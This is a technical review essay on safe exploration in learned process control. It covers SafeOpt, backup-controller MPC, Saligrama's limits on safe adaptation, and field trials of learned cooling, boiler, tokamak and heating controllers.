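SafeOpt picks its next test from the safe settings that could be the best or could enlarge the safe region, choosing the one whose score is most uncertain (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024). It can find only the best setting that a chain of safe tests can reach from the starting point (*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, 2016). If a band of dangerous gains separates two good regions, SafeOpt explores only the one where it started.

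This argument depends mostly on the assumed slope limit of 50 points per unit. If the true limit were 100, the first test at 0.5 could score as low as 45. Records made under a single gain contain no information about the slope, so the limit has to come from physics, a simulator or experience with similar plants.

SafeOpt also needs error bounds on its estimated scores, and the usual bounds depend on a measure of how complicated the score function is. Fiedler and colleagues say that this measure is very hard to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. As far as they know, every implementation had replaced the proper bounds with rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee. They propose a version whose safety guarantee uses the slope limit but not the complexity measure. However, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding a valid slope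 limit isn't trivial either.

### A controller to fall back on

Other methods explore while the plant is running, but only where it can still be brought back to safety. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), the controller plans several steps ahead with a learned model and a bound on that model's error. Every plan must end in a set of states where a trusted backup controller can keep the plant safe from then on. If the controller finds no new plan like this at the next step, it follows the old one and then hands over to the backup. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) also restricts exploration to states from which the plant can return, and focuses its tests on the edge of the safe region, where they can enlarge it.

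In a working plant, the existing controller is the obvious backup. But its years of safe operation cover only the states that normally occur, so they don't show that it could recover the plant from other states an exploring controller might reach.

The bound on model error is a second difficulty. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) requires only a linear model that some controller can stabilise, and learns the nonlinear remainder during operation. But records made under one fixed control rule may not determine even a linear model.

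In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or offline data. Before each action, their method adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the total would exceed a set limit, the cautious policy acts instead. They tested this on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five training runs, the car met the safety constraint throughout and ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy.

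Two features of that experiment don't carry over easily to a plant. The budget limits the expected total cost of a run, which is weaker than forbidding any violation. The method also learns in separate runs, and operators can't reset a refinery between runs the way someone can put a toy car back at the start.

### Exploring only while it pays

Dual control considers how each action affects both current performance and the information available later. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) presents a modern version that works out when to stop exploring. At each decision, the controller computes one plan that respects the limits under the worst outcome still plausible and another that assumes the most favourable outcome. If the plans' costs differ by more than a threshold, better knowledge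 may be worth having, so the controller steers towards uncertain conditions while still respecting the limits in the worst case. It stops exploring once the difference falls below the threshold.

Each period of exploration provably ends after a finite number of steps and, with high probability, keeps the plant within its limits throughout. In a one-day simulation of a district heating network, running costs were comparable to those under a controller with a perfect model.

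The assumptions are strong, however. The effect of the supply temperature on the internal states of the controller's neural network was taken as known, so the controller had to learn only the 14 numbers that convert those states into the measured temperature and power. It also needed a bound on the error in its initial guess and a safe set of states in which to end each plan. An archive with little excitation may leave the effect of the supply temperature on the internal states uncertain.

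### Retuning from old records and a few new tests

*UQ-ACE* (Guerrero, González and Rojas, 2026) comes closest to the case of an owner with a full archive. Its method starts from historical closed-loop records made under 30 different tunings and searches for the smallest change to a controller that makes it meet a performance specification. If nobody logged the tuning, an engineer can often work it out from the recorded errors and inputs.

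A statistical classifier learns from these records which tunings pass and proposes a nearby one to test. The method then draws 1,000 dynamics models that are plausible given the data. It allows the test only if the controller would be stable with that tuning in at least 97 per cent of them. Each test provides more data for both the classifier and the models.

The test used a simulated compressor with a PID controller whose step response was too slow or otherwise out of specification. The table gives averages over 100 runs from each of three faulty tunings, with both flow and pressure measured.

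| Starting tuning | New tests, with stability check | New tests, without | Unstable tests per run, with check | Unstable tests per run, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 34 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Second | 21 | 30 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Third | 19 | 32 | 0 | 0.22 |

The check reduced the number of tests and eliminated the unstable ones. In a second set of cases, where the models used only the pressure and the control input, the older method without the check had no unstable tests either, so the check made little difference.

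Thirty tunings are more than many loops will have on record, since many keep the same one for years. Two clearly different gains were enough to recover the heater's dynamics. The check also covers only stability near one operating point, so a controller that passes could still push the pressure past a limit.

The result of the check can depend heavily on prior assumptions. Guerrero and colleagues assessed one candidate controller twice with the same data, changing only the statistical assumption about how many terms the dynamics contain. The estimated probability of stability was 60 per cent under one assumption and 23 per cent under the other. Both estimates would have failed the check, but the gap between them shows that the data were not enough to settle how likely the controller was to be stable. Schoellig and colleagues also warn that Bayesian regression becomes overconfident if its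 chosen terms cannot describe the real dynamics.

### When the evidence has to come first

All these methods presuppose that the permitted tests are informative enough. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, asks when they are not.

Saligrama requires a single rule for choosing actions to keep the probability of any violation below a small number η under every model that was plausible at the start. The rule may respond to data, so it can behave differently on different plants. Saligrama measures regret against a safe controller designed with knowledge of the plant.

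The central concept is commitment, the first action after which no safe continuation remains if a particular alternative model is true. A lorry driver who is unsure of the vehicle's height commits by passing the last exit before a low bridge. Reaching the bridge gives the driver strong evidence about the height, but too late to justify the decision. Saligrama therefore counts only information from before the commitment and measures how well it distinguishes the two models.

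#### A machine with finite headroom

Suppose a machine runs for T rounds. In each round, the controller picks a power level u between 0 and 1 and earns u. Running the machine may use up thermal headroom, d, which must not fall below zero and never recovers:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − θuₜ².

A healthy machine has θ = 0 and can run at full power forever. A worn one has θ = θ_high = 0.5. Both start with d₀ = 4. The controller cannot measure d, but after each round it receives a reading equal to θu plus random noise with standard deviation σ = 1.

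Until the controller has ruled out wear, it must keep 0.5 times the sum of u² at or below 4, so the sum of u² can be at most 8. A round at power u provides (0.5u)²/2 = u²/8 nats of information. A nat is a unit of evidence, and one nat typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by about 2.7. The most that safe operation can ever provide is therefore

θ_high d₀/(2σ²) = 0.5 × 4/2 = 1 nat.

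Probing more gently for longer doesn't increase the total information available here, because both the information and the headroom used are proportional to u². Eight rounds at full power use the whole allowance and yield 1 nat, and so do 800 rounds at a tenth of full power. With the heater, by contrast, a gentler probing signal could compensate by running for longer.

Saligrama sets the permitted risk at η = 1/T², or one in a million for 1,000 rounds. A controller that exceeds the allowance on a worn machine breaks the limit, so it may make that mistake at most once in a million. Evidence that strong amounts to about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. In its simplest form, the lower bound on regret is

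G(½e^(−I) − η) − Tη,

where I is the information available before commitment and G is the reward that only a committed controller can earn. For 1,000 rounds, the term in brackets stays positive until I reaches about 13.1 nats.

On a healthy machine, a controller that has been told the machine is healthy earns 1,000. One that stays within the allowance earns at most about 89, by running at a constant 0.089, so G is about 911. With 1 nat, the formula gives a loss of at least 167. Saligrama's exact version of the bound is much stronger. It limits the probability that a safe controller leaves the allowance on a healthy machine to about 9.5 per cent, so the expected loss is at least 824.

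Over 10,000 rounds, the informed controller earns 10,000 and the cautious one about 283. The available evidence is still 1 nat, while the evidence required has risen to about 18 nats. The loss therefore grows in proportion to time, and the average loss per round does not shrink towards zero, although it did when regret grew like √T.

This growth rate depends on the healthy machine using no headroom. If it used a little, even the informed controller would eventually have to slow down, and the loss would grow like √T. The cautious controller would still miss a fixed share of the possible gain. Saligrama also proves proportional growth for a linear plant with a quadratic cost, where the controller doesn't know which of two inputs uses up a hidden margin.

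#### Changing the experiment

A different sensor can supply evidence that the existing data lack, which a better estimation method cannot do. Suppose the controller could measure the remaining headroom with the same noise. After using half the allowance, a healthy machine would have 4 units left and a worn one would have 2. Each further reading would then provide 2²/2 = 2 nats of evidence for telling them apart, even with the machine idle, so seven readings would be enough.

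The obstacle also disappears if headroom recovers. If the machine regained 0.1 units per round, the available evidence would grow to 1 + 0.025T nats after T rounds, and a cautious controller could reach 13.8 nats in expectation after about 510 rounds.

Partial knowledge can be useful. In another of Saligrama's examples, a fault affects one of eight components, and the controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds before it has to act. Treating all eight as possibly faulty gives an average reward of 0.16 per round over the whole run, compared with 1 for a controller that knows where the fault is. Safely ruling out some components leaves an average of 3.6 candidates and raises the reward to 0.39.

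### When the safe action is the test

In Saligrama's opposite example, a vehicle repeatedly drives towards a wall and must stop before reaching it. The reward is its speed at a fixed distance D from the wall, where it starts braking as hard as it can. The braking strength θ is unknown but lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2θ), so the highest safe speed is √(2Dθ).

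With D = 1, a speed of 1.0 is safe even for the weakest brakes. If the true brake strength θ is 1, the best speed is 1.41, and a controller that always stays at 1.0 loses about 414 units of reward in 1,000 stops. But every stop produces a noisy measurement of θ under full braking, the vehicle's safest action. The controller can therefore calculate a range for θ, choose the highest speed that is safe for the lowest value in that range, and go faster as the range narrows.

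Saligrama proves that this rule keeps the risk of any collision below 1/T² and that its regret grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average loss per stop tends to zero. The proof assumes brakes that don't wear and a return to the same starting position after each stop.

The controller also has to use the low end of the range. If it used its best estimate, it would overestimate the brakes half the time, and more data would make the overshoots smaller but no less frequent. It would have an 82 per cent chance of at least one collision by the eleventh stop. Treating the best estimate as exact, known as certainty equivalence, is often efficient without hard limits, but it is dangerous when the best operating point lies exactly on a limit.

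Most earlier work on safe adaptive control concerns plants that resemble the vehicle. According to Saligrama, those results assume that deliberate excitation, noise or the safety limits themselves keep the plant moving enough to produce informative data. Under such conditions, one method for linear plants with probabilistic limits achieves regret of about √T.

### What a critic could reject

The finite-headroom result assumes that operation must be safe under every plausible model, but an owner might accept a weaker standard. If 99 per cent of such machines are healthy, a rule like Guerrero and colleagues' 97 per cent threshold would allow full power before the first test. This removes the obstacle, but one machine in a hundred overheats, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the 99 per cent estimate. That may be reasonable for a fleet of cheap pumps with good failure statistics, but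 it is much harder to defend for a single reactor with no comparable fleet.

Relaxing the permitted risk of one in a million helps less than one might expect. At a risk of 1 per cent over 1,000 rounds, the simple bound stays positive below about 3.2 nats, and the machine provides 1 nat. The owner would have to accept a risk of about 9 per cent before that bound disappeared.

A more practical change is to limit total violation over time. Saligrama notes that the theorem doesn't cover such limits, and that in a related problem they make nearly optimal learning possible by allowing exactly the tests that the stricter rule forbids. A building owner could reasonably accept 20 hours a year slightly outside the comfort range, but no similar allowance would be acceptable for explosions.

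The standard of comparison is also open to question, because an owner may only want to improve on what is already in place, and a safe controller can be worth installing even if it falls far short of the ideal. The theorem proves that a loss is unavoidable when there is too little information before commitment, but it doesn't prove that a safe route to the better operating point exists when there is plenty.

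### Sorting the tests within one plant

The room for safe experiments can vary widely within a single plant. In a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket and a catalyst that slowly loses its activity, for example, an engineer working within the normal temperature range can move the jacket setpoint by a degree, watch the response and move it back. The test has no lasting effect and can be repeated every night for a month, so the main drawbacks are the time it takes and some loss of product quality. Safe exploration methods suit this case well, provided that their slope limits or error bounds are valid.

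Running the reactor hotter might increase output, but it might also age the catalyst, so each hour of testing would use up some of the catalyst life that the test is meant to protect. Fatigue in an aircraft structure, which Saligrama mentions as a variant of the headroom problem, poses the same difficulty. Before such a test, the engineer should calculate how much evidence it could produce if it used the whole margin. If that is too little, measuring catalyst activity directly may help more than any choice of test signal. Ageing a sample of the same catalyst in a laboratory could also help, to the extent that the sample behaves like the catalyst in the reactor.

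At some higher temperature, the reaction would run away, so no one may deliberately test the reactor there. Tests at lower temperatures can show how the response changes as the reactor gets hotter, but engineers have to use reaction chemistry, small-scale experiments or records of past accidents to determine where runaway begins.

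## What happened when learned controllers ran real plants?

Since 2018, several research groups have put learned controllers in charge of working plants, mostly for heating or cooling, and published the results. The results are hard to compare because one report gives fan power savings over a few afternoons and another gives a whole cooling plant's energy use over three months. For each trial, it helps to know what data the controller learned from, how much those data varied, and whether anyone ran experiments to add to them. It also matters how far the controller could depart from past practice, what took over when it failed, and what the researchers measured.

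### Three hours of exploration against a week of records

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial at Google that compared operating records with data from a deliberate experiment. On the server floor, dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a cold-water valve, blow chilled air into the aisles between the racks. The aim is to keep aisle temperatures and air pressures near their targets while using little fan power and water. The existing system used a separate PID loop for each unit, plus software that rebalanced the units when some did too much of the work.

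The new controller used MPC with a linear model that predicted the next state from the last five readings, taken 30 seconds apart. The engineers built the floor's layout into the model by making each sensor's predicted reading depend only on nearby units and by using the same coefficients for parts of the floor with the same layout.

They trained three versions of this model, each on its own dataset. The first dataset came from three hours of exploration, in which each fan speed and valve opening followed its own random walk. Past records supplied the safe range for each walk, and a rate limit prevented large jumps. The second was a week of ordinary PID records, 56 times as much data as the first. The third covered three hours under a controller that kept re-estimating the model and acted as if the latest estimate were exact, within the same kind of safe range. Each version then controlled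 the floor for about a day.

| Training data | Average cost | Adjusted cost | Readings kept in the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours of exploration | 115.9 | 110.2 | 85.8% |
| One week of PID records | 116.6 | 117.9 | 77.2% |
| Three hours under a controller that trusted its own estimates | 139.9 | 140.4 | 87.9% |

The cost combines fan power and water use. On the unadjusted figures, the controller trained on the week of records did almost as well as the one trained on exploration data. Server loads were similar in the three tests, but the incoming water was somewhat warmer in the third, and the controllers did not hold their temperature and pressure targets equally well. Lazic and colleagues therefore kept only the readings close to those targets. In these readings, the cost was 6.5 per cent lower with the controller trained on exploration data than with the one trained on records.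 It was also 3 to 11 per cent lower in each of four combinations of server load and water temperature.

The adjustment accounts for most of the gap. If both averages weight all readings equally, the discarded off-target readings had an average cost of about 150 for the exploration model and about 112 for the records model, so leaving them out removed some of the exploration model's most expensive moments. One day per model is too little to determine how much money exploration saves, but the trial does show that three hours of exploration were at least as useful as a week of records.

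The model trained on records also kept temperatures and pressures near their targets most of the time, although its errors were the largest of the three. This is a better result than Lazic and colleagues' assessment of the records would suggest, since they judged them too narrow for identifying the dynamics. The PID loops had kept the temperature of the air leaving each unit a fixed amount above that of the incoming water, so a model could learn that relationship and miss the effect of the valve.

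The controller that treated its own estimates as correct produced the worst training data. The model trained on these data had the highest cost in all four combinations of load and water temperature. The data covered a wider range of inputs than the PID records, but none of that variation was exploratory. This can happen because, as in the heater example, a wrong estimate can lead to a gain whose results agree with the estimate.

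The final experiment compared one day of the exploration-trained controller with a week of PID control, with both using the PID loops' temperature targets. After a similar adjustment, the average cost was 116.7 for the exploration-trained controller and 142.2 for PID, though PID was cheaper when the load was light and the water cold. The controller's monetary cost was 94 per cent of PID's, and this fell to 90.7 per cent when it controlled the aisle temperature directly. Some of this saving came from running the floor slightly closer to its limits, which better tuning of the PID loops might also have allowed.

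### Rules that always chose the same settings

The records were much less useful in the two commercial cooling plants in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. DeepMind and Google built the controller with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, including the temperature of the chilled water, the flow through the pumps and the number of cooling towers in use.

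The existing controller was a fixed set of rules, and the team had less than a year of its records. Because the rules were deterministic, many settings never changed. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use well, but their predictions often did not depend on the settings at all, the same fault seen earlier in room-temperature models.

#### Testing the response before deployment

The team could not detect this fault from ordinary prediction error, so it wrote tests for it. Each test started from a recorded situation, changed only one setting and compared the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expected. One test raised and lowered a chiller's temperature setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked the predicted energy use. Another switched off one of two chillers when the building needed little cooling, which should save energy. The team combined a few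 dozen such tests into a single score, the average gap between predicted and expected changes, scaled so that different quantities could be compared. This score became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

The expected changes came partly from cooling engineers and partly from the historical data, for example from comparisons of periods with similar loads but different numbers of chillers running. A test based on the records can be biased if operators or rules turned on the extra chiller because of something that wasn't recorded. The tests also cover only the effects somebody thought to check, but they are still a far better guide to control than forecast error.

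To pass the tests, the team reduced the model's inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. With fewer measurements, a network is less likely to infer the rules' usual settings from the state and ignore the actual settings. The team accepted that these changes sometimes increased forecast error.

Even then, the model did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by discarding the data recorded under the old rules, though there was about ten times as much of it, and training only on data from the new controller's operation. A month of operation gave about 10,000 examples, and the team retrained the model every day.

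The controller also experimented deliberately. In 95 per cent of its decisions, it chose the setting with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for how much the predictions of ten networks differed. In the other 5 per cent, it gave settings credit for larger differences between the predictions and chose at random among the promising ones.

#### Three months of alternating days

At each plant, the rules and the learned controller ran on alternate days for three months. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Compared with rules that engineers had already tuned before the trial, the learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

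The savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days the equipment ran close to full capacity, so the controller had fewer choices to optimise. At one plant, the cumulative saving grew during the trial, but the team also fixed software faults and the weather changed over the same period, so better learning may explain only part of the growth.

The learned controller had to obey 59 limits on its actions and predict whether its choice would break any of 24 limits on measurements. Handwritten rules decided how many chillers to run. If the learned controller found no permitted action, or broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the old rules took over until an operator switched the learned controller back on. It stayed within its limits about as often as the old rules did, and both sometimes broke limits that the engineers had set too tightly.

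The system succeeded by learning on the plant, and the old records played a small part by the end. Luo and colleagues had no time to test the system with individual parts removed, so we don't know how much each remedy contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

### Two thousand hours from narrow records

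The strongest evidence that narrow records can support safe control comes from a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained a controller on past records and ran it in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours in total. They report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no violations of the temperature limits.

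One room had about 20 months of records and the other about 15, or roughly 180,000 and 140,000 samples at five-minute intervals. Each sample had over 100 measurements and settings. PID loops had run the cooling units throughout, and staff had seldom changed the temperature setpoints. Fan speeds and valve openings therefore covered a narrow range, and some fans ran at almost constant speed for long periods.

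The researchers added no exploration to these data and used no simulator, but they did introduce the controller gradually. The data centre's operator first let them control four of the 11 units in one room and four of ten in the other, while PID loops ran the rest. They later controlled six units and then all of them. They apparently did some tuning in these early runs, since they report that giving more weight to estimated reward improved the savings up to a point.

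As in TD3+BC, a penalty during training keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, but the method sets no fixed limit on how far an action may differ from them. In operation, the system averages the policy's last five outputs, which prevents sudden changes. The temperature limits appear only as penalties in the reward, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not be enough to ensure safety in some conditions.

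#### What time-reversal symmetry contributes

Unlike ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the method uses two pieces of physical knowledge. The first is a map of the room, given to the network, that shows which cooling units and sensors are close enough to influence one another. The second is time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics keep the same form when time runs backwards.

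To use the symmetry, the researchers train two models. Let z be the network's internal description of the room and v its description of the action. The forward model f(z, v) predicts how z will change over the next step. The reverse model g starts from the later state and predicts the change back. Training penalises

‖f(z, v) + g(z + f(z, v), v)‖²,

which is zero when the two predictions cancel. If the forward model predicts that an aisle will warm by 0.2 °C, the reverse model, starting from the warmer aisle, should predict a change of −0.2 °C. When the policy is trained, the same penalty discourages actions for which the two models disagree.

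This condition cannot supply a control response that is missing from the records. In the heater example from the earlier sections, the true model, x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u, can be run backwards with x = (x′ − 0.5u)/0.9, so its forward and reverse changes cancel exactly and its penalty is zero. The false model x′ = 0.3x − 0.25u, in which heating cools the room, also has zero penalty because it can be run backwards with x = (x′ + 0.25u)/0.3.

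The symmetry may still help by favouring simpler models that extrapolate more smoothly. To test this, the researchers built a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. In six-hour runs at low and high load, the policy trained with the symmetry clearly saved more energy than the one trained without it. But the testbed's records were more varied than the data centre's, so the test does not show how much the symmetry contributed when the records were narrow. The map of the room reduced forecast errors on past data, but this again measures only forecasting.

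The testbed also allowed comparisons that would have been too risky in the data centre. Conservative Q-learning and an older reinforcement learning method used little energy but let the air get too warm. The new method kept the air within the temperature limit in every run.

#### How large the savings were

The 14 to 21 per cent reduction is in the energy used by the room's cooling units as a share of the energy used by the servers. In the first room, this share was about 4.4 per cent under PID control and 3.4 per cent when the policy ran all the units, so the saving was about one per cent of the servers' energy. These figures exclude the chillers that supply the cold water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, which could have moved some of the work to the chillers, but the researchers saw no noticeable change in water temperature or pump speed.

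The best-controlled comparison covers five days in May. PID ran both rooms for the first two days, and the policy ran four units in each room for the next three, when server loads were similar. The share fell by 15 to 18 per cent in one room and by 14 per cent in the other. The higher figures of 20 and 21 per cent come from comparing runs in late October and November, when the policy ran all units, with the PID runs in May. Before-and-after checks in the autumn also showed a clear fall, so the season is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In a longer test in the second room, the policy and then PID ran four units for two weeks each. Energy use was lower under the policy at every level of server load.

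Zhan and colleagues note that a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so small changes in speed can save a lot of power. Slowing every fan by 7 per cent would cut fan power by 20 per cent. When the policy ran only four of the 11 units, it must have slowed them more. If all units had used equal power before, those four would have had to slow down by about 18 per cent to save 16 per cent overall. The relation between speed and power comes from physics, so the policy didn't have to learn it from the records. It only had to learn how far it could slow the fans before the aisles got too warm.

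#### Why these records may have been enough

The existing controllers differed, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experience of Luo and colleagues. In the commercial cooling plants, many settings were constant throughout. In the Chinese data centre, PID loops moved the valves, and sometimes the fans, as server loads changed. A PID loop's memory of past errors can also make records informative, as explained earlier. The PID records from one test period include a short episode of drastic changes in fan speed and valve opening. A few such episodes in 15 months could have taught the model a good deal.

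Google's trial also produced a workable controller from records of PID loops on a server floor. The controller's adjusted cost was 117.9, well below the 142.2 recorded for PID, although the two figures come from different days and temperature targets. Records from feedback loops that move the actuators continually may therefore support modest improvements in server-room cooling. Nobody has shown that the models in either data centre had the right control response. The sensitivity tests from the commercial cooling plants would be a good way to check this.

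### Advice for operators of coal-fired boilers

Some of the same researchers had earlier applied offline learning to power stations. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that four coal-fired plants in China adopted. The system learned from one to two years of data recorded while human operators ran the boilers with partial automation. After the team merged related signals, each record held 100 to 170 measurements and 30 to 50 control inputs, such as the positions of the valves that feed air to the burner. Sampling every 20 to 30 seconds gave one to two million records.

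The system first trains a neural network to simulate the boiler, then trains a policy on both real and simulated data. Two filters limit the use of simulated data. One adds small random changes to the network's inputs and rejects a prediction if it varies too much. The other estimates how often each combination of state and action occurs in the records and reduces the reward for rare combinations.

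Like the detectors discussed earlier, the filter for unstable predictions would tend to accept a network that ignores the control inputs. The tests used in the commercial cooling plants would reject such a network.

In the published tests at a power station in Nanning, operators adjusted the boiler according to the system's recommendations for 1 to 1.5 hours. Within about an hour, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 per cent at three levels of output. Improving efficiency by even half a per cent in a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. The exhaust gas was also cooler and the ash contained less unburnt carbon, which suggested better combustion.

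The tests were too short to establish a lasting improvement. Each figure is the largest rise above the starting value, and efficiency would sometimes rise within an hour even with no change in strategy. Alternating the old and new strategies over several weeks, as in the commercial cooling plants, would have separated the system's effect from such drift. The operators also acted as a safeguard because they carried out each recommendation themselves. The tests therefore show how skilled operators did with the system's advice, but provide little evidence of how it would run a boiler alone.

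### Learning from 15,000 fusion experiments

Tokamaks confine hot plasma with magnetic fields. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control* (Char, Abbate and colleagues, 2023) used records from 18 years of work on DIII-D, the San Diego tokamak mentioned earlier. The training set held 15,534 runs, known as shots, and 268,702 time steps of a tenth of a second. Researchers plan shots for different scientific purposes, so the archive is probably much more varied than that of a plant making the same product every day.

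The controller set the total power and torque of the particle beams that heat the plasma and make it rotate. Its two targets were the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic pressure and the difference in rotation between two places in the plasma. The team first trained a neural network to predict the plasma's evolution, then used reinforcement learning to train the controller on that model.

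Even with so much data, the model explained only 46 per cent of the variance in the relative pressure one step ahead on the most recent tenth of the shots, and it underestimated its errors. Char and colleagues think this is partly because recent shots differed from earlier ones. Long archives from ordinary plants may have the same problem after years of repairs and equipment changes.

They did not penalise uncertain predictions, because choosing the strength of the penalty would have required tests on the device. Instead, they trained the policy on many plausible versions of the dynamics and kept the simulated plasma within the range that covered the middle 95 per cent of the data. This approach relies on the versions differing enough to include one close to the real dynamics.

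During a session on DIII-D, the team used the model to plan a sequence of beam settings in advance, which worked well. They also tried feedback control, in which the policy reacted to measurements during the shot. This was harder, though it showed promise for the pressure target. Apart from the beam settings, the test shots mostly followed an earlier reference shot, which kept them close to familiar conditions. Of the deployments covered here, this one had the fastest dynamics and some of the most varied records, and its results were more mixed than those from the cooling systems.

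### Controllers trained in simulators

If the records are too narrow, engineers can build a simulator from physics and use the records only to adjust it. The learned controller can then try anything in the simulator without endangering the plant. A trial at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany, shows what can go wrong. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trial, in which a reinforcement learning controller ran a heating network with a boiler, heat storage and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity.

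The engineers modelled the plant's equipment and its local control logic in detail, then calibrated the model with measurements. Over a two-day check, the simulated electricity total was within 6 per cent of the measured total, and the gas total was within 5 per cent. Some calibrated values were at the limits of their permitted ranges, a sign that the model or the measurements still contained errors.

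In the table, lower is better for cost, temperature shortfall and emissions. The shortfall is how far the heat supply fell below its target temperature. The running time measures wear, since frequent starts damage the gas-fired units.

| Measure | Rules, simulated 90 days | Learned, simulated 90 days | Rules, real 3 days | Learned, real 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
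| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Running time between starts (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In the simulator, the learned controller beat the rules on every measure except wear. On the real plant, it did worse than the rules on four of the five measures, with a temperature shortfall more than three times as large. It kept the plant stable, but it never used the second gas-fired unit and frequently switched the storage between charging and discharging. It behaved this way in the simulator too, so an engineer could have noticed the odd strategy before deployment.

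Three days is a short test, and the storage started at different temperatures in the two real runs. The small differences in cost and emissions may therefore mean little, but the difference in heat supply is harder to dismiss. The controller could choose only among a few preset levels and had to keep each gas-fired unit running for at least three hours. The old rules would take over if the storage temperature left its safe range. These precautions protected the equipment but couldn't correct errors in the simulator's predictions.

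#### Savings measured inside a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation that regularly receives data from the plant it represents, so it can follow changes in the equipment. In data centres, it can be used to train a controller and to check the controller's actions before they reach the cooling system. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines a physics-based simulator with models fitted to data. The design simulates each proposed action, replaces unsafe ones with the nearest safe action and lets an expert approve the choice.

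A calibrated digital twin of a real data centre matched the measured power of the whole cooling plant to within 1.86 per cent. In the twin, the best learned policy used 4.09 per cent less energy than conventional rules. This saving has not yet been confirmed on the physical plant, although the abstract refers to case studies on a real cooling system.

The twin was calibrated only on recorded conditions, but the saving depends on the policy choosing different fan speeds and water temperatures. The twin's physics may predict the effects of those new settings correctly. The Darmstadt trial shows why an owner should still measure them, since its simulator also reproduced recorded energy use fairly well. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy with the energy actually saved.

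Other projects plan a more gradual path. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid-cooled computers, describes how the controller would move from simulation to a small physical testbed, then to "shadow mode" in a data centre and finally to phased use in production. In shadow mode, the learned controller receives live data and calculates its actions, but the incumbent continues to run the plant. This can reveal software faults, missing measurements and obviously bad choices, but it can't show the result of a good-looking action that differs from the incumbent's, because the plant never receives that action.

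The adaptive controller in the distillation projects described earlier depends less on a simulator if the column's data contain enough information to correct the initial model.

### What the successes can support

The table compares the six real trials by what the controllers learned from and what protected the plant.

| Plant | Training data | Exploration on the plant | Main protection during the test | Length of main test |
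|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google server floor | Three hours of exploration, in the best version | Yes | Limits on the range and speed of every change | About a day per model |
| Two commercial cooling plants | The new controller's own operation | Yes, in 5% of decisions | Old rules and limits on actions | Three months, on alternating days |
| Chinese data centre | 15 to 20 months of PID records | None added | Gradual introduction, with PID on the other units | Over 2,000 hours in total |
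| Coal-fired boilers | One to two years of operators' records | None added | Operators made every change | 1 to 1.5 hours per test |
| DIII-D tokamak | 15,534 past shots | None added | Other settings mostly from an earlier shot | One session |
| Darmstadt heating network | Calibrated simulator | None added | Old rules | Three days |

The Chinese data centre is the only case in which a policy learned from ordinary automatic records, with no added exploration, directly controlled the plant in a test lasting many weeks. This success shows that narrow records can support a better controller, but it does not show how often they can, especially as all the runs took place in two rooms of one facility.

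Slow dynamics make such successes easier because the controller has many chances to correct small prediction errors before they matter. A wrong control response is still dangerous, but people and older systems have more time to deal with it. In the heater example, a controller based on a false model multiplied every temperature error by 1.5 at each step. With five-minute steps, a one-degree error would take about 20 minutes to reach five degrees, long enough for an alarm and a handover. With steps of a tenth of a second, as in the tokamak data, it would take less than half a second.

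The retained safeguards make it harder to tell what the learned policy achieved alone. In the commercial cooling plants, the old rules took over after certain failures. A good safety record in such a trial is evidence about the learned policy and the fallback together, which is what an owner would install. That record doesn't justify removing the fallback. Reports would be more useful if they gave how often handovers happened and what caused them, alongside the energy saved.

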